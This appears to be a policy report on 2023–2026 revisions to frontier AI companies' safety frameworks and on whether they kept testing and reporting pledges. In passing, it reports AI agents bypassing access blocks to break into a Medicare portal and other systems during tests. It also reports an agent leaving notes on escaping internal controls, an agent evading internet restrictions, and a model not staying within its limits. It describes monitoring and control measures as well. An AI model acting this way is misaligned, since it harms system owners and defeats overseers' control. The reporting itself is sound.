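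The difference between the columns matters most for new biological weapons. Suppose a model could replace one of the few scientists able to design a pathogen as harmful as COVID-19, and Anthropic couldn't yet protect the weights from a well-funded attacker. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until the risk was acceptable. Under the new policy, it would apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon, and report on the remaining risk. It could then release the model if its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy judged that the benefits justified doing so.

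GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It did give up a promise about future models, for which the necessary safeguards may be very expensive or may not exist yet.

The new version is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Anthropic now publishes thresholds and describes the safeguards it thinks each one requires, but reserves the right to proceed without those safeguards. Its best defence is that the Seoul commitments allow companies' approaches to evolve.

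### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic replaced the old promise with an agreement to publish two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will grade its progress publicly and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how its data retention rules affect its safeguards. Starting projects is an easy goal to meet, though the company did replace it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

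Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. In it, the company must describe the threats, test results and safeguards, and say whether it thinks its models have crossed the thresholds and whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. This is more than a system card usually contains, since a reader can learn whether the company considers its own safeguards insufficient.

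Anthropic faces stricter requirements if it relies on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe what it has done to persuade governments to act, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. These self-imposed duties are evidence that Anthropic has not quietly abandoned its promise.

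Anthropic's commitment to outside review is weaker than its description suggests. The company says it will work towards having independent experts publicly review its reports. But it must arrange a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the conclusions. For a model just below that threshold, Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report without outside review, unless the trust asks for one.

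### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also wrote down three situations in which its competitors' behaviour would change its duties:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
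- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay anything.

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. Neither duty to delay applies to a model merely because it could help make biological weapons. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automating AI research, so a model that gave expert help with weapons but fell below that threshold would not trigger either duty.

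A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI seems largely responsible for doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, normal progress makes AI training nine times more effective in a year, and doubled progress makes it 81 times more effective, because two years' gains (9 × 9) fit into one.

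In July 2026 Anthropic clarified this definition, which made it harder to meet. Suppose progress without AI's help would have slowed to a factor of three a year, and AI kept it at nine. AI would have doubled the rate by fitting two years of progress into one (3 × 3 = 9), but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress hadn't accelerated. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement rather than steady progress. The definition is fair for that purpose, but it is less suitable for deciding when outsiders should look at a company whose AI is doing much of its research.

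### Later versions and the critics

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, and gave the trust the power to demand outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In July it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in a public report, but stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must still see the complete report, and the others get a lightly edited version.

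Every company is already free to pause, so that freedom is no substitute for the old promise. The trust's new power is more useful because someone other than the executives can now start a review.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic, for instance, because it had promised to stop if necessary. The blogger also described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, and expected the text to have only some influence on what the company does.

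An Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought it would reduce risk. The employee also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other companies did not. The new policy may be better than the old one, but people who trusted the old one may still have a legitimate complaint.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

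OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It tracked four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. It rated each one low, medium, high or critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect in April, replaced a rule that OpenAI could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was rated medium or lower. OpenAI now rates the model's abilities and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it no longer sets a rating that the safeguards must achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable precautions. That makes the change sound bigger than it was, because OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous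 abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. The old and new rules could therefore lead to the same decision.

OpenAI more clearly weakened its commitment on persuasion. Its models no longer had to stay below a threshold for persuasion risk before release. Instead, OpenAI said it would address this risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release.

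OpenAI's new criteria help explain this. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Political manipulation would probably work too gradually to qualify. But a gradual risk can still be serious, and a company that waits to notice it among its users will already have released the model.

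In May 2026 OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's AI law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's contents include risk tiers for manipulation, hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code names. Legal requirements apparently led OpenAI to restore some attention to a risk it had dropped when it was free to choose.

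OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a lower one called "research categories". It promised to study these risks and, if it found a dangerous ability, to raise its safeguards in consultation with the US government. It set no High or Critical threshold for these risks.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. According to Fortune, the clause could apply even to a model with critical risk.

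The conditions are better than nothing, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment. But requiring stronger safeguards than a rival's is a weak limit if the rival has almost none. Companies could also keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another, each remaining slightly more careful than the worst. OpenAI would itself judge whether its adjustment made matters worse.

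The revision had strengths. OpenAI required protection against misaligned models when it used powerful models widely inside the company, as well as when it sold them. It started tracking AI self-improvement as a separate risk, and said that if a model became critical, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Decoder noted that OpenAI would also begin publishing reports on how well its safeguards work.

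In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version clearly better than the old but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. Its main complaint was that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework didn't commit it to much. The rule on halting critical models has a similar weakness, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate and can end the halt by writing a standard it already meets.

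### OpenAI after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI then found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its framework was no longer enough and that it would "evolve" the framework.

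The changes it described were stricter. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above a certain level use tools. Previously it had monitored only the work it thought riskiest. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

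In September OpenAI went further, saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also said that frontier training should have no live internet access.

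But OpenAI doesn't seem to have put these rules into a new framework. In late September it was still working on one to codify its safety cases, and the posts on its *Safety* page dated 7 October to 9 November don't include a revised Preparedness Framework. Rules in blog posts can still change what a company does, but they are easier to drop because OpenAI hasn't promised to keep a changelog of its blog.

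It is also unclear who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI may already have scaled back a promise about outside evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for independent evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four well-regarded groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The critic thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which sets a lower standard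 than Altman's pledge. The programme is a pilot, so the company could still expand it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, it recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and added a section on models that might deceive their developers. It also said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This provision is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require Google to announce that it has held back a safeguard or to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

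In September Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed its persuasion category. Two leading developers reached opposite conclusions about a similar risk in the same year, which suggests that neither the science nor the market forced OpenAI's decision.

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical one. But it defined a critical model as one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so even a very dangerous Meta model would not count as critical if a rival's model already provided the same help. In 2026 Meta replaced this framework with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and began to assess loss of control as well.

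xAI published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out that the draft applied only to unspecified future models that weren't yet in development. The deadline passed in May without a new version, and xAI published its final text in August.

The final version of xAI's framework is more definite than the earlier one and includes numerical limits, which most frameworks lack. It says xAI's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can tell whether a score meets these limits, but they aren't very strict. A model that lies 49% of the time on the honesty test would pass, and the limit on restricted requests covers how often a model refuses rather than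 what it could do for someone who gets past the refusal.

### Can a company bind itself alone?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise was competition. It wrote that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do useful safety research and influence policy. The world could then end up less safe than if that developer had kept going.

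This claim is stronger than the claim that pausing is expensive, and it depends on indirect effects. Suppose a careful company's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a careless rival's have a 3% chance. The total risk is about 4%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the rival's risk by more than one percentage point, perhaps because the rival gains customers and money or because the careful company stops producing research that the rival would have used.

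That could happen, but nobody has shown that it would. A pause by a leading company might also have the opposite effect, by alarming governments into acting or giving rivals an excuse to slow down. Anthropic has a better case if a rival's model already gives terrorists the same help, because holding back a similar model then prevents little harm. But if every company relies on this argument from marginal risk, total risk can keep growing.

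Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind. Changing a rule in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure. But because the change came this early, it is not evidence that the old promise was impossible to keep.

According to the companies, most of the earlier changes had little to do with rivals. Anthropic narrowed its security standard because it thought insider theft mattered less, and it tested less often so that it could improve the tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories when it adopted new criteria for severe risks. Competition may have been an unstated motive, since fewer tests and weaker security requirements make it easier to release models quickly. But competition doesn't explain xAI's missed deadline well, because publishing a document doesn't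 delay a model's release.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

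So companies can pause on their own for weeks without losing their place among the leaders. This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because that argument is about a pause that might last until someone invents better safeguards. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, since its own agents had just attacked another company. It might not pause for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it. Still, these pauses make it harder to argue that any promise to pause would be ruinous. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, or for particular dangers such as new biological weapons.

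Anthropic could also have kept its old promise and written a clearer exception, much as OpenAI did. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it confirms that a rival has behaved recklessly. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its serious competitors are careful. So when the companies can't tell what their rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic may proceed.

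That will often be the case, because companies keep most of their tests and safeguards secret. Both companies want common rules for this reason. Anthropic says that outside bodies should decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI has called for international standards to solve "collective action problems". OpenAI has also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models pass an agreed level of ability.

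OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text, and published its own models' results. But InfoCom reported that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI also said it had made its September decision without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic would need to know this about every serious competitor before its promise to match their precautions took effect.

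## Have companies tested and reported as promised when they released models?

Companies have usually tested their models before release, or say they have, but several have published the results late. Google took nearly five weeks to publish detailed safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI took about six weeks to publish any for Grok 4. The pledges set no deadline, so it is often hard to say whether a late report breaks one. Companies have also held back some models, though in most cases no published rule clearly required them to.

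### Early access for the British institute

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At Bletchley Park that November, Sunak said that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release.

By the following spring, the arrangement seemed to be failing. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised a Politico report that Google DeepMind had given the institute access to its models before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* took the report as a sign that voluntary agreements were weakening.

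Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies couldn't meet burdensome requirements in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

UK AISI gave a more positive account in 2024, saying that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. This is compatible with the Politico report, since a single company could have supplied that model. By November the institute had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The total probably includes models that were already public, because it had tested several of those in April. But late that year it also tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5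 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so two of the three companies in the Politico report had begun to cooperate.

Neither the government nor the companies had published detailed terms, such as which models the promise covered or how early the institute would get them, so outsiders can't establish that anyone broke the agreement. But in early 2024 three companies were doing less than Sunak had told the public to expect.

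Access was still uncertain in October 2026, when Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. This may be because the American government had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos models earlier that year. Such controls can prevent a company from giving a foreign institute the early access it promised.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three promises that seemed to apply. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish a report, including its safety evaluations, on every major release more powerful than the state of the art. It had also accepted the G7's voluntary code of conduct in October 2023 and the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Both ask companies to report publicly on what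 their models can and can't do.

Google answered on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. But TIME reported that Google had already given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, days earlier. If a release that wide counts as experimental, a company could delay reporting on any model by using the same label.

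Google published the first model card 22 days after the release and included little about safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with detailed results. Google concluded that the model had made significant progress in areas including hacking but wasn't yet dangerous. It also said that outside testers had taken part, but didn't name them.

The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, avoided saying whether Google had complied. When a member of parliament asked the technology department in July, Feryal Clark (2025) replied for the department in a written answer, *Google*, that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was in discussions with the major developers.

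On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI (2025) published. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their work.

In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. Google described these tests as part of its "development process", which suggests that they happened before release. But it told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its other testers.

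PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* makes a more careful case than the letter. It argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly broke paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders are involved. The first charge is weak, because under paragraph I companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and Google says it did its own tests in time. The second is stronger, because Google wouldn't tell reporters in April whether governments had tested the model and didn't do so until August. Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII doesn't require an explanation for each model or set a deadline.

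The White House promise is the hardest for Google to evade, because it called for a report on each major release. Google eventually published a report that researchers could still use to check the company's reasoning, but it came too late to help anyone who had to decide in the first month whether the model was safe to use.

Other companies' reports were late or short that spring. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously. Nolan reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one.

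### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and didn't plan to publish a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

OpenAI has a good case based on the wording of the White House and Seoul pledges, which apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A company can reasonably say that its second-best model does not meet that standard.

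The argument is weaker for programming, because OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, especially coding ones. The Seoul text doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leading models overall or only in one dangerous area, and a model could be mediocre at most things but still be the best available at writing malware. GPT-4.1 probably wasn't the best at that, but a short system card would have let outsiders check.

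OpenAI became somewhat more open about its testing in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It still said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, but it launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal test results more often, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of a TechCrunch story.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. It had not joined the White House commitments, but it had promised at Seoul to report its models' capabilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

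Some of the harshest criticism came from xAI's competitors. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Futurism quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a rival but found xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Both had an interest in making xAI look bad, but the report was in fact missing.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's release. xAI may have published it even later, since TIME wrote on 29 August that the company had not published any safety report for the model.

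With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, depending on the product version. xAI gives the human experts' score as 22%, though the full test also has questions with images. The company described the model's expert-level biology as its area of highest concern and said it had installed filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. The card doesn't include the installation date, so a reader can't tell whether the filters were in place on 9 July.

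Grok 4 met the limits in xAI's safety framework. It answered at most 1% of clearly harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks, and it lied in 43% of cases on the honesty test, where the limit is 50%. But xAI published the final framework in August, weeks after the model went on sale, so it could have chosen limits it already knew Grok 4 would meet. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk.

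Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, written for its customers, also describes the model less favorably than the model card does. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Both accounts may be accurate, because xAI's low rates depended heavily on a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) that told Grok 4 what to refuse. A customer who builds a product on the model may write a different prompt.

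xAI's reporting has improved since. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, describes safety testing before deployment. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is much longer and includes results for hacking, biology and jailbreaks. Its conclusions still need careful reading. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, about the same as Grok 4, although this time the test included images. xAI now described the model's dangerous knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold".

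### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was about safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) the same day, and in it treated a model as "High" risk for hacking for the first time.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against misalignment because the model was rated High for hacking ability. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group found no sign that OpenAI had added them. It accused OpenAI of violating its framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

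OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were meant only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

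OpenAI weakened this defence by admitting that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project also pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI said the new model could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Such tasks don't necessarily require long-range autonomy in the framework's sense, but the description makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked it.

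OpenAI also explained its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the rating. If the rule was unclear, the company could have clarified it before knowing which model would be affected. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the rule ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation of its rule may be what its staff always intended, but outsiders can't see the discussions that would settle this. In February, California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Without a ruling, OpenAI has been interpreting the rule it wrote.

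### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to look up public spending on medicine. When the portal refused it access, the agent got around the block. It opened public and non-public files and wrote to files on the system, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

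The harm seems to have been small. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that the portal holds national statistics, not individual records, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent reached patients' data. The Australian government was angrier about how it learned of the breach than about the harm.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing old tests for misbehaviour. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and didn't mention it. On 10 September, 30 days after the discovery, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox where researchers report security flaws, which slowed the news reaching ministers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and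 texts revealed delays in Canberra too, so Australia may have been responsible for some of the delay.

OpenAI said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A few days of checking would have been reasonable to avoid wasting people's time on a false alarm. But OpenAI could then have told Australia what it suspected and kept investigating, so that officials could search their own logs sooner. Altman may not have known about the breach when he met Marles, which would mean that news of an intrusion into a government system had not reached OpenAI's chief executive in three weeks.

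OpenAI does not appear to have broken any pledge, though it left a government uninformed for a month. The Forum's information-sharing agreement is between its member companies, and its guidance on briefing governments is voluntary. The Seoul commitments mention sharing details with "trusted actors", including a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the US government. None of these sets a deadline for telling a foreign government that a company's agent has broken in. Australia set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

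Other developers were also slow to tell the public. Google acknowledged on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. Google may have told those companies earlier.

### When the tests cause the harm

Companies have promised to test their models for hacking ability, but in 2026 some of the tests led to real attacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on 4 August that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They listed earlier warning signs, including notes one agent had left explaining how agents could escape OpenAI's internal controls, and some tests that had run with monitoring systems disconnected. Staff reportedly struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once.

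These details are allegations that the attorneys general took from press reports, some of which relied on anonymous sources. If they are true, OpenAI was keeping its promise to test while neglecting the people the tests might affect. The collective pledges, which were written on the assumption that the danger came after release, contain little about running an evaluation safely.

Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July. A week later it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It has since resumed the evaluations. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

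Anthropic's safety framework sets thresholds for what a model can do and doesn't appear to cover a faulty test environment, so the halt was probably voluntary. It was sensible, but a developer that stops testing learns less about its newest models and, unless it also delays their release, has to rely on older or narrower results. UK AISI faced the same problem when it paused its riskiest hacking tests that summer.

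### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected users and testers, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

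Those findings make it hard to dismiss the decision as marketing, because Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's simulated company network. Anthropic's framework doesn't seem to have required the decision either. The two duties to delay in its February policy apply to models that can automate AI research, not to models that are good at hacking. The Seoul commitments might have required restraint if Anthropic had set a threshold for hacking and judged that Mythos Preview would exceed it. As it was, Anthropic could probably have released the model more widely without breaking a written promise.

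OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came closer to being required by its own rules, because its framework calls for a halt when a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level for hacking. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI didn't formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, so it paused before the framework strictly required it to, though it could foresee the requirement.

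The September pause, by contrast, began after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. No capability threshold required this, because OpenAI was responding to the agent's behavior rather than to a new level of ability. Still, the incident made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had adequate safeguards for a Critical model.

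Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The framework arguably required this too, since it calls for protection against misalignment before a powerful model goes on sale. But OpenAI decides what protection is sufficient, and in February it had read a similar rule narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had been determined to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it could have tried another narrow reading.

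The series continued after one version was held back. By 1 December, UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed the institute's hardest cyber range in every run.

Outsiders know about the pauses mostly from the companies' own announcements and can't easily check how much work stopped. The table lists the main cases, including those where no promise clearly applied.

| Company | Promise | Conduct | Response |
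|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | Early access for the British institute, 2023 | Reportedly gave none before release by spring 2024 | Anthropic: hard to implement. Meta: the American institute comes first |
| Google | White House, G7 and Seoul promises to report on models | Detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came after 34 days | The release was "experimental"; Google kept its commitments |
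| OpenAI | White House and Seoul promises to report on frontier models | No system card for GPT-4.1 | It isn't a frontier model |
| xAI | Seoul promise to report on models | Grok 4's model card came at least six weeks late | No reply to Fortune; an adviser said xAI had run tests |
| OpenAI | Own framework: misalignment safeguards | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without them | The rule applies only with long-range autonomy |
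| OpenAI | No pledge with a deadline | Told Australia of the Medicare breach after 30 days | It was validating the facts |
| Anthropic | None clearly required a halt | Stopped external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, later resumed them | Disclosed three break-ins during tests |
| Anthropic | None clearly required restraint | Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | Feared the model's hacking ability |
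| OpenAI | Own framework: halt work on a Critical model until it specifies safeguards | Paused some training in August 2026 | Couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical |
| OpenAI | No capability threshold required a pause | Paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 | Wanted more safeguards before resuming |
| OpenAI | Own framework: misalignment safeguards, arguably | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its limits |

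## What could make the testing standards enforceable?

California and the European Union can already fine a large AI developer over how it handles severe risks. In California, a developer can break the law by not following its own safety framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry regulator, and Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The regulator and the evaluators could discover that a company has broken a commitment, but neither can yet punish the company for it.

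### American state laws

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks: California, New York and Illinois.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

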